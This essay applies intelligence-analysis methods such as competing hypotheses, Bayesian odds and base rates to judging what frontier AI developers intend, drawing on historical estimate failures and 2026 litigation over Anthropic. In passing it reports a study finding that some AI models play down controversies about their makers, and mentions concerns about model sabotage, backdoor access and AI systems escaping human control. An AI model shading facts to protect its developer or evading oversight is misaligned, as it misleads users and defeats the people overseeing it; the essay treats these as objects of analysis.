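# Structured intelligence methods for assessing the intentions of frontier AI developers

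## What does it mean to assess a developer's intentions?

Assessing an AI developer's intentions means estimating what the company plans to do, including what it would do in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. A government might want to know, for example, whether a company would delay a powerful new model if its safety tests looked bad. The company may have published a policy that promises a delay, and its chief executive may have repeated the promise to a legislature. These promises are only limited evidence, since outsiders may never have seen the company make that choice with a rival about to launch and investors waiting. Intelligence services have faced similar questions about foreign governments for decades, and some of their analysts wrote down step-by-step methods for answering them. These methods, now called structured analytic techniques, are meant to make an analyst's reasoning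 explicit and less biased, but hardly anyone has tried them on an AI company.

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, includes both those that train such models from scratch and those that significantly extend an existing one, for instance by training it further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify. Whether other companies do depends on how close to the highest level of capability their models must be.

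Several groups need to know what frontier AI developers intend to do. A defence ministry has to decide whether to build a supplier's model into its systems. A regulator choosing between voluntary commitments and binding law has to guess what companies would do without the law. A developer thinking of slowing down has to judge whether its rivals would use the gap to overtake it. Intelligence agencies have an interest too. The *IC Fact Sheet* (2023) from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, proposed that US collectors give priority to non-public information about foreign AI plans. Outside evaluators need to check companies' safety claims, and the audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes would give them deep access to private company information for this purpose. Such an audit can establish what a company does now, but a promise about next year is harder to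 audit. Most observers have no such access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models internally, could draw on only limited public evidence.

### Intention, capability and forecast

An intention is what an actor plans to do, including what it would do under stated conditions, while a capability is what it is able to do, whatever it plans. In the example of the delayed model, a company could sincerely plan to delay but lack the capability, which requires tests good enough to reveal the danger and enough money to go without the new model's revenue for some months.

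A forecast of behaviour is distinct from an assessment of intention or capability. It gives the probability that a delay will happen, which depends on intention, capability and other factors, such as whether the tests look bad, whether the board replaces the chief executive, and whether a government steps in. A forecaster might put the chance of a delay next year at 3% and still believe that the company firmly intends to delay if the tests look bad, because the forecaster expects the model to pass. If the tests never look bad, events will not show whether the forecaster was right about that intention.

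An assessment should also separate a developer's motives from its intentions. Two companies may both plan to hold back a dangerous model, one because it fears the harm and the other because it fears lawsuits. This difference doesn't matter for the government's question until something removes one motive but not the other. A law shielding developers from liability, for example, would make it matter a great deal, because the second company would lose its reason to hold the model back.

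Most official and expert work on frontier AI measures capability. A 2026 US executive order, discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. It asks developers whose models pass the threshold to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The same organisation's report on a September 2025 meeting of policymakers and experts, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), recommends capability thresholds and better information-sharing with developers. Forecasting also focuses on capability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review surveys, prediction markets and computing-trend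 models, which mostly estimate when a given level of capability will arrive. This focus is understandable because evaluators can test a model directly but have no comparable test for a board of directors.

### A government's judgment of one developer

In 2026 the US government judged a developer's intentions, and two courts examined that judgment. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, had asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Department designated the company a supply chain risk. In a March court filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, it argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour if the company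 felt its red lines were being crossed.

That sentence combines a claim about capability (Anthropic can interfere) with a claim about conditional intention (it would if provoked). The capability claim weakened first. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court it has no visibility into the model and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that only one factor specific to Anthropic then remained, which the government called "trust".

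With the question reduced to intention, the judge looked at whether the government had acted as if it believed its own assessment. Days before the designation, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had proposed obtaining Claude through the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling supplies that the nation needs. Immediately after the designation, the Department was still pursuing a contract and writing "we are very close here". It later discussed work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive settings. The judge found none of this consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage and concluded that the government had wanted to punish a critic. The court was thus inferring the government's intention by asking which explanation the evidence counted against. Part of the inference is open to dispute, because a buyer can badly want a product and still distrust its maker, and compulsion is one way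 to deal with a supplier who is useful but unreliable. The contract talks are harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reached the opposite result under a different statute, upholding the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority treated motive as largely irrelevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also located the capability in training instead, reasoning that Anthropic might have no back door into a deployed model but shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department cannot stay on an old version for ever. The dissenting judge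 read "manipulate" in the statute as requiring subversive and deceptive acts, which would have made intention central again.

The majority wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" what Anthropic might do, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A fear can be reasonable at almost any probability. If failure in the middle of a military operation would be bad enough, a 2% chance may justify changing suppliers, so the ruling is not a finding that Anthropic probably would interfere. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would likely rehear the case.

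### Where structured techniques came from

According to the California court, the government's entire written rationale for the designation was a four-page memorandum that came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Structured techniques exist largely to stop people from reaching a conclusion first and supplying the reasoning afterward.

The best-known structured methods come from Richards Heuer, who wrote a series of articles for analysts inside the US Central Intelligence Agency between 1978 and 1986. He reviewed cognitive psychologists' experiments on how people make judgments from incomplete and ambiguous information, and explained in plain language the findings that seemed relevant to intelligence work. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects the articles and includes a chapter on the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts rate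 how consistent each item of evidence is with every hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In a foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the agency, recalled forecasts that rested on plausible premises, followed logically from them, won nearly unanimous agreement and turned out "dead wrong". He took Heuer's research to show that expertise alone does not prevent such errors. The warning also applies to assessments of AI companies, where the people who know a firm best have often worked there, invested in it or fallen out with it.

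For about two decades, these methods were "largely optional tricks-of-the-trade", as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) put it in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which reviewers attributed in part to intelligence failures. According to the paper, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 then "mandated" structured techniques in US intelligence production, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. The paper adds that agencies adopted most of the techniques because they seemed sensible, with little effort to test whether they worked.

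### How much should a piece of evidence move an assessment?

Probability theory has an exact answer to this, Bayes' rule, and it gives a standard against which to hold any less formal method. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, one chance for and nine against. In odds form the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

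Suppose, using invented numbers, that we want to estimate how likely a company is to delay a powerful model after bad tests. Among companies that faced a comparable choice, one in ten held back the product. That figure is the base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases (the reference class), before considering evidence about the case at hand. The evidence here is that the company postponed a minor product last year after a worrying test. If 40% of the companies that would delay the powerful model would have done this, and 10% of those that would not, the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is 4 chances in 13, or about 31%.

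An analyst who starts at 50% has prior odds of 1 to 1, which the same evidence raises to 4 to 1, or 80%. The two analysts agree on how strongly the postponement counts as evidence, but they end 49 percentage points apart. Much of the argument over whether an AI company is sincere may be similar, with people debating the evidence when they actually disagree about the prior probabilities. ACH does not help here because, as Mandel and colleagues point out, nothing in the procedure ensures that analysts consider base rates.

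Further evidence narrows the gap between the two analysts, provided it is independent. A second item with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring the first analyst to 64% and the second to 94%. But a speech in which the chief executive describes the same postponement adds almost nothing, and multiplying by 4 again would count one event twice.

Evidence is diagnostic when it is more likely under one hypothesis than another, so that the likelihood ratio differs from 1. Plenty of striking evidence fails this test. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) described the closed-model companies' push for scrutiny of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer cannot revoke access to such a model or repair its safeguards after release. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser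 David Sacks, say the scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that entrench the biggest firms. A company might issue these warnings because it was worried or because it wanted to hobble its competitors, and since both kinds of company would issue them, the warnings alone barely change the odds between the two explanations.

Whether evidence is diagnostic also depends on which hypotheses one is comparing. In an exercise that Mandel and colleagues set for British analysts, 90% of the people in each of two fictional tribes were under 40, compared with 10% in each of two others. If a detainee is under 40, that favours either young tribe over either old one by 9 to 1, but it doesn't help distinguish between the two young tribes. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) has a similar limit. Its experiments show that some AI models play down controversies about the companies that made them.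 A company might have trained its model to do this to protect its reputation, or the model might have picked up a self-preserving habit that nobody asked for. The results identify which models behave this way but provide no evidence about why.

### What has anyone published on AI developers?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to the intentions of an AI developer. The closest related work is an October 2023 brief on costly signals in AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Costly signals are statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender, either immediately or if it later backs down. One of the brief's three case studies covers private companies and the release of large language models. The brief classifies signals by their costs, with the caveat that companies may assess those costs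 differently from governments.

Other work borrows from intelligence practice for related purposes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) applies open-source intelligence, the systematic use of public information, to detecting AI systems that escape human control. Its interviews with practitioners yield a rule for assessing developers, which is to treat them as interested parties and give their safety publications the same scrutiny as anyone else's reports about themselves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that structured analytical techniques are "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment", but it refers to tools such as scenario planning and threat modelling, which map what could go wrong rather than what a developer plans to do. Sarma and colleagues come close to the problem of assessing intentions when they argue that companies should themselves track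 how far AI has automated their research, because outsiders who tried to infer it from indirect signals would be "far less reliable". A developer's plans should be harder to infer than the current extent of its automation.

Informal assessments are common. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI, compares what the heads of AI companies have said with what their companies have done. One entry contrasts Amodei's view that governments should create testing and auditing regimes with Anthropic's lobbying against the testing and auditing that California proposed. The contrast is worth recording, but a company might oppose a particular bill because it wants no regulation, or because it wants regulation and thinks the bill is a bad one. The entry doesn't show which reason applies.

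## Can outsiders know what an organisation intends?

Scholars of international relations have debated for decades whether governments can know each other's intentions. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, is among the most pessimistic. He holds that great powers can almost never be confident that their peers mean them no harm. If the same is true of companies, analysts cannot promise to work out a developer's plans.

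Rosato (2015) argues in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* that outsiders have trouble knowing a state's intentions, partly because only a handful of people know its plans for using force, even in an open democracy, and they can lie if pressed. Everyone else must work from indirect clues, which can fit an aggressive state as well as a peaceful one. A state that wants only security may still plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Joining an international institution shows little if the institution cannot punish members who break its rules. Past behaviour is a guide only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same circumstances at home and abroad. States also have reasons to mislead, whether they are aggressors hiding their plans or peaceful states trying to look fierce. Even someone who learned today's plan would not know next year's, because leaders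 can be replaced or change their minds.

Rosato made this case in a journal article, and *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) replied to it. He returned to the case in a 2021 book, in which the chapter *Against Optimism* rejects six arguments that states can sometimes read each other's intentions. Optimists say that firsthand information occasionally gets out, that declarations, interests and actions can each be reliable guides, that several weak clues can add up to a strong one, and that today's intentions help to predict tomorrow's.

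The argument about weak clues is better than Rosato allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has done five things, each 1.5 times as likely if it would delay a dangerous model as if it would not. Any one of them would raise an analyst's probability that the company would delay from 50% to only 60%. If the five are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 7.6, which raises the probability to 88%. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a company that wants to look careful might do all five for that reason, and then the probability should stay near 60%.

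Rosato also sets a high bar for confidence, because he asks whether a state can trust a rival that may one day threaten its survival, where even a 5% chance of error is alarming. A regulator deciding whether to inspect a company two or four times a year can use a much rougher estimate. Companies are also subject to laws in a way that great powers aren't. Courts can order them to hand over emails, and securities law punishes them for misleading investors. Their staff also leave and talk, so a company's private plans are easier to discover than a government's war plans. But knowing those plans helps little if they later change, as they may when a company suddenly replaces its chief executive.

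### Signals and indices

Some clues to an organisation's intentions are harder to fake than others. In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. *Robert Jervis*, a profile by a colleague (Snyder 2000), describes signals as indications of intention that a liar can send as easily as an honest actor can. An index is evidence of future behaviour that would take too much sacrifice to fake, or that is too much a part of what the actor is. A blog post promising caution is a signal, while a company's debts are closer to an index, because they show how soon it needs revenue and hardly anyone would borrow billions just to influence how others see them.

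Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, and an index probably becomes less reliable once the actor learns that people are watching it. If journalists judge AI companies by the size of their safety teams, a company can move engineers into its safety team without changing their work.

Statements can be informative even when they are easy to make. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models negotiations in which a threat is easy to make but may damage the whole relationship, including on matters unrelated to the dispute. A state that cares little about the issue has reason to keep quiet, so a threat is some evidence that the state cares. Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two restrictions on military use was only words at first, but it put the company's whole relationship with the Department of War at risk. A company that cared little about the restrictions would probably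 have dropped them. The refusal doesn't show whether Anthropic cared on principle or because its staff and other customers did.

The refusal showed resolve, but the Department said it was worried about sabotage, and it is harder for a company to show that it would never do something. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states face the same asymmetry, mainly because constraints change. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while stronger states can still hold it back, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers struggled to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. An AI company that accepts government testing while it needs government contracts is in a similar position, and its behaviour would reveal more about its intentions once it had little to lose by refusing.

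Honest actors may also avoid reassuring gestures that require too great a sacrifice, so the absence of such gestures is weak evidence of bad intent. Yoder notes that the United States has had trouble telling whether China's reluctance to contribute to global public goods meant hostility to the existing order or just a wish to let others provide them. A developer's small contribution to shared safety research is ambiguous in the same way. Yoder concludes that reassurance is difficult, a much milder claim than Rosato's.

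### Which evidence do governments use?

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied what observers did notice rather than what they ought to notice. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews with former officials, to reconstruct British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

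Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. They paid attention to tone of voice, mannerisms and mood, and used what they had felt in a meeting to persuade colleagues who hadn't been there. Neville Chamberlain and other British ministers repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his mind about Soviet aims. Stansfield Turner, one of Carter's intelligence chiefs, recalled that he had to credit Carter with perhaps understanding the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, better than the agency did, because Carter had met him.

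Intelligence organisations judged intentions by counting weapons. Britain's military chiefs inferred from the pace of German rearmament that Germany was unlikely to risk war until it was ready, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. Yarhi-Milo found that American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts projected Soviet forces using assumptions about Soviet intentions and then inferred those intentions from the projections.

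Both habits would transfer easily to AI. A minister may become convinced of a company's sincerity over dinner with its chief executive, while an intelligence agency counts chips and data centres. The circular reasoning would transfer too, because any estimate of a company's computing power in 2028 rests on assumptions about what the company plans to build, so it can't be independent evidence of those plans.

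Officials often disagreed about what the same costly actions meant. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not take the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a sign of expansionist aims. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw no reassurance in Gorbachev's concessions. Neither man changed his view in office, and both still defended it after leaving, which suggests that they weren't just speaking for their departments. *Price of Peace* reports two survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Americans' existing beliefs similarly affected how they read a costly signal.

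Some of this was probably bias, but Yarhi-Milo's officials started with different views, and different prior odds alone can keep people disagreeing. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, also warned against the label. To someone using one eye, a golf ball close up and a basketball far away can look identical, and a person who guesses wrong hasn't distorted the evidence. Jervis thought that evidence about other states' intentions is usually like this. He added that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, was not noticeably more open-minded than the people who were wrong.

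Refusing to revise an assessment at all is harder to defend, since evidence with any diagnostic value should shift the odds a little. Still, Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who had judged the adversary correctly, because that would have required knowing what the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union believed their own intentions to be. Her firmest finding is that leaders and intelligence agencies paid attention to different evidence when assessing the same adversary. In the two American cases, she found no sign that leaders used the agencies' formal estimates to reach their conclusions.

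### Whose intention is a company's intention?

People in this debate speak of a state's intentions as if a state had a mind. Irfan (2023), in the review *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, asks whether and how the intentions of individual leaders add up to the intention of a state. The same difficulty arises for companies. Founders may want to build a particular technology, investors may want a return within five years, and safety researchers may have joined to slow development down. Observers tend to overlook these differences. According to adambrown.info's summary of *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis hypothesises that people see others' behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is, and that they treat the foreign ministry's position as the whole government's. The equivalent mistake with AI companies is to treat the chief executive's latest essay as the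 company's plan.

Even when every member of a group is honest and votes, adding up their views can give the wrong prediction of what the group will do, because the outcome also depends on the voting procedure. Suppose a board of three will delay a model only if the model is dangerous and the company can afford to wait. One director believes both. Another believes the model is dangerous but the company can't afford to wait. The third believes the company can afford to wait but the model is safe. A majority believes each condition is met, yet only one director would vote to delay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An outsider who interviewed all three directors and tallied their beliefs would predict a delay, and would be wrong unless the board voted on each condition separately.

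An analyst therefore has to establish who decides, and by what procedure, before asking what anyone wants. Anthropic's filing to go public shows how much this can matter. Fortune described the company's voting structure in October 2026, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other shareholder matters, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, so public shareholders have almost no control. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

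Anthropic's new shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they cannot force the company to race by voting. They can still influence the decision from outside by selling their shares, because a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money for computing power. An assessment should therefore focus on the trustees, the directors they elect and the founders, including how the seven founders settle disagreements among themselves. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The assessment should be redone if the founders lose control or the trust's power is amended.

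Formal power is sometimes weaker than it looks. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. An analyst who had read only the company's charter would have known that the board could dismiss him but would not have expected his return.

### Would private records settle it?

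Rosato is pessimistic partly because outsiders cannot see private plans. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of what they would learn if they could. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He later sued, arguing that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had accepted his money for a charitable mission and then turned the organisation into a business. By the trial in April and May 2026, the litigation had made public the founders' emails and parts of Brockman's diary.

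In September 2017, during talks about creating a for-profit company, Musk emailed the others telling them either to leave and do something on their own or to continue as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. That November, Brockman wrote in his diary that he didn't want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because that would have been a lie if they were converting to a b-corp (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later.

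Musk's side read Brockman's diary as evidence that the founders were preparing to abandon the mission while keeping a donor happy. OpenAI answered with other records from the same period, in which Musk himself had favoured a for-profit company and wanted to be its majority owner and chief executive. On OpenAI's reading, Brockman was thinking aloud during a negotiation.

The diary entry shows that at least one person had considered a conversion before Musk left, but it is much less useful for telling whether this was a settled plan or an open question. Someone might write such a sentence because he had decided to break a promise, or because he was undecided and therefore unwilling to make one. Witnesses at the trial could add their recollections, but they were recalling their plans from more than eight years earlier, and a great deal of money depended on the answer.

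The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, which Tabios (2026) put at $150 billion in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The claims failed because Musk filed them too late, so there was no ruling on whether the founders had betrayed the mission. The verdict therefore does not vindicate OpenAI's intentions. It's possible that OpenAI had no single intention in 2017, and that the people involved wanted different things and had not yet had to choose between them.

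### Plans that depend on what rivals do

Much of what a developer plans is conditional, often on what another company does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. So even OpenAI cannot give a plain yes or no answer to whether it intends to keep its safeguards.

Conditional plans have an odder problem, which philosophers have studied in nuclear deterrence. A government threatens to retaliate against a nuclear attack to prevent one. If the attack comes anyway, the threat has failed, and retaliation would do great harm for no useful purpose. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* sets out the resulting puzzle. On some fairly plausible assumptions, a rational agent cannot really intend to retaliate, because it can foresee that it would have no reason to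 do so once attacked.

A developer's promise to stop at some level of danger, whatever its rivals do, may have the same weakness as a threat to retaliate. The executives who make the promise may mean it, but when the moment arrives they may reason that stopping alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. The parallel is loose, since a company that stops at least avoids doing harm with its own model, whereas retaliation only adds to the harm. Still, sincerity today is not enough, and an analyst should ask what reasons the company would have to keep or break its promise at the time.

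Two companies can also each be willing to stop if the other does. Both might then stop, or both might carry on for years while truthfully saying that they would rather not. Because the same intentions can lead to either outcome, an observer who sees both companies racing learns less about what either one intends than it seems.

### From wants to choices

Jervis, too, defined intention by how a state expects to act in future contingencies, but he added that such expectations are seldom well-developed plans and that an actor may not know what it would do. Analysts therefore have reason to ask what observable choice a company would make under conditions stated in advance, rather than what it wants.

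| Question about wants | Question about a choice |
|---|---|
| Does the company care about safety? | If its own tests put a finished model above its published danger threshold, will it release the model within 60 days without the safeguards its policy requires? |
| Does it want regulation? | If a bill contains the testing rules that the company has endorsed in public, will it lobby to weaken them before the final vote? |
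| Would it slow down if others did? | If its two closest rivals accept a training pause with outside verification, will it accept the same terms within 90 days? |
| Do its investors control it? | If its largest investors publicly oppose a delay that the board has announced, will the board keep to it? |

An analyst can bring motives back into the assessment by varying the conditions. For example, the analyst can ask whether the company would release a model above the danger threshold if a rival were about to launch, and again if no rival would launch within a year. If the answer changes from "it would release" to "it would wait", the analyst believes that competition drives the decision, and has stated that belief in a form others can dispute. The analyst can do the same with money, by supposing that the company has cash for three months or for three years.

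Many of these conditions will never arise exactly as written, and if one does, the company may hide what it did. Smaller versions arise more often. A developer that has never faced a catastrophic test result has probably faced a worrying one in the week before a launch and had to decide whether to postpone.

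## How well have past assessments of intentions done?

Governments have declassified many old intelligence estimates and held public inquiries into some of the worst, so outsiders can often check them against what the other side was planning. Analysts have misjudged a few hugely important decisions, but researchers who count large numbers of judgments usually find that most were right.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

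In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping far more weapons to Cuba than before. *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a joint estimate that the US intelligence agencies issued on 19 September, concluded that the main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The agencies considered whether Moscow might install nuclear missiles able to reach the United States, which they thought would bring a considerable military advantage. But they thought a submarine base more likely, and wrote that either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had approved the missiles months earlier, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

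In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Sherman Kent (1964) defended the estimate, which the CIA board he headed had produced. Observers in Cuba sent more than a thousand reports in the six months to mid-October, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of those should have made analysts stop and reconsider, but none had arrived when the board finished its work. Without direct evidence, the board reasoned from precedent. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises and must have known how furious Americans were about Castro, so a gamble on this scale seemed out of character. Kent's explanation for the error was that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

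The board correctly predicted how the United States would react, but it was wrong about the reaction Khrushchev expected. A CIA (1964) working paper reconstructing the affair concluded that, until at least September, he thought the United States would very probably acquiesce. According to Michael Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, Khrushchev thought the Americans would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. Smith found no sign that the board ever questioned its assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were. He blames mirror-imaging, which is assuming that another actor reasons as the analyst would. The CIA's director, John McCone, had argued since August that the Soviets would take the risk.

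Nobody can say exactly how wrong the estimate was, because it gave no probability. *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a 1969 CIA article by Abbot Smith, pointed out that the text never said outright that missiles were improbable, although any reader would have concluded that they were. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, remembered it as having ruled out a strategic base "without reservation". The drafters might have meant a 30% chance or a 3% chance, and 30% would have been reasonable given their evidence.

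### Israel, 1973

Israeli military intelligence entered 1973 believing that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the concept". It was based on good sources, including Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official close to President Anwar Sadat, and it probably described Egyptian policy accurately until October 1972, when Sadat told his generals that they would fight a limited war with the weapons they had.

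Israel had false alarms before the war of October 1973. That spring, Egyptian forces moved towards the Suez Canal and several sources warned of war. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on a higher state of alert, at considerable expense. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose.

In early October, Egypt massed troops along the canal for what it called an exercise, while Syria moved its army forward on the Golan Heights. On 4 October, Soviet advisers' families began to leave both countries. Zeira's analysts believed that Egypt was holding an exercise and that Syria feared an Israeli attack. On 5 October, they still rated the probability of war as low. That night, Marwan warned that war would begin the next day, and on the afternoon of 6 October both countries attacked.

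The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, blamed persistent adherence to the concept. The analysts had reasonably explained each troop movement as part of an exercise. The departure of the Soviet families was much harder to explain this way, because advisers don't usually send their children home for an exercise. This diagnostic evidence should have made the analysts ask whether the concept was still true.

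Zeira had been right in the spring, which made matters worse because it looked like proof of the theory. It was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Sadat may have planned to attack in May and then postponed. If so, Elazar had been close to the truth and Zeira had been lucky.

### Iraq, 2002

The US estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and "is reconstituting its nuclear program". After the invasion, the US government sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group found no stockpiles, and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

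The analysts had reasons to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and was now buying high-strength aluminium tubes that could have been used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. But inspectors had left in 1998, much of the information was old, and the Department of Energy's specialists thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. According to the summary in *National Intelligence Estimates*, a Senate committee reported in July 2004 that the estimate's drafters had relied more on an assumption that Iraq had the weapons than on an objective evaluation of the evidence.

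In much of their reasoning, the agencies inferred capability from intention. The argument was that Saddam Hussein wanted weapons of mass destruction and was behaving as if he had something to hide, so he probably had them. (The Iraq Survey Group thought he wanted to keep Iran guessing about whether he did.) This was a fair first guess, and an estimate of 60% or 70% would have been defensible, but the agencies made the mistake of writing as though they knew he had the weapons.

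An earlier failure may have pushed them towards certainty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far more advanced than Western agencies believed. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) describes how agencies respond to public blame of this sort. The easiest lesson is not to repeat the last mistake, and an agency can do that simply by raising the alarm more readily. It then misses fewer real threats but reports more imaginary ones, without getting any better at telling them apart.

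### Russia and Ukraine, 2021–22

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then withdrew some of them. When it massed troops again in the autumn, US and British intelligence concluded that President Vladimir Putin was preparing a full invasion. US officials told reporters in early December that the plans involved up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022 President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

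Several European services had seen the same build-up but doubted that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right to predict an attack. He said French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion.

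The French correctly judged that invading Ukraine would be a blunder, but wrongly inferred that the Russians would see this too. Kent's board had made the same mistake sixty years earlier. American officials overrated the Russian army, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days. That error may have helped them read Putin's intentions, because he seems to have expected an easy victory too.

Better reasoning should not get all the credit for the difference. The Americans reportedly had detailed intelligence on the Russian plans, and although they shared their conclusions widely, allies did not always see the sources. Some Europeans also remembered that Washington's last major warning, in 2002 about Iraqi weapons, had been false. It was reasonable for them to give the new warning less weight, but not to dismiss satellite pictures of an army taking up position.

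### Two ways to get a base rate wrong

One common mistake is to ignore how rare an event is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 large troop build-ups end in invasion. Field hospitals with fresh blood supplies appear in 80% of the build-ups that end in invasion and 10% of those that don't. In 100 build-ups, an observer would see the hospitals before 4 invasions and in 9 or 10 build-ups with no invasion. The chance of invasion once the hospitals appear is therefore about 30%, but an analyst who knows only that they precede most invasions might say 80%.

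The opposite failure is to treat a rare event as impossible because it has no precedent. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *k* times in *n* opportunities, estimate the chance that it will happen next time as:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule starts by assuming that every underlying rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This assumption is crude, but the rule never gives a probability of zero. If Kent's board had counted 20 earlier occasions when Moscow could have placed missiles abroad but had not, the rule would have given a probability of 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. That would have been ample reason to take more photographs of western Cuba, where the United States had cut back its flights in September for fear of losing a plane.

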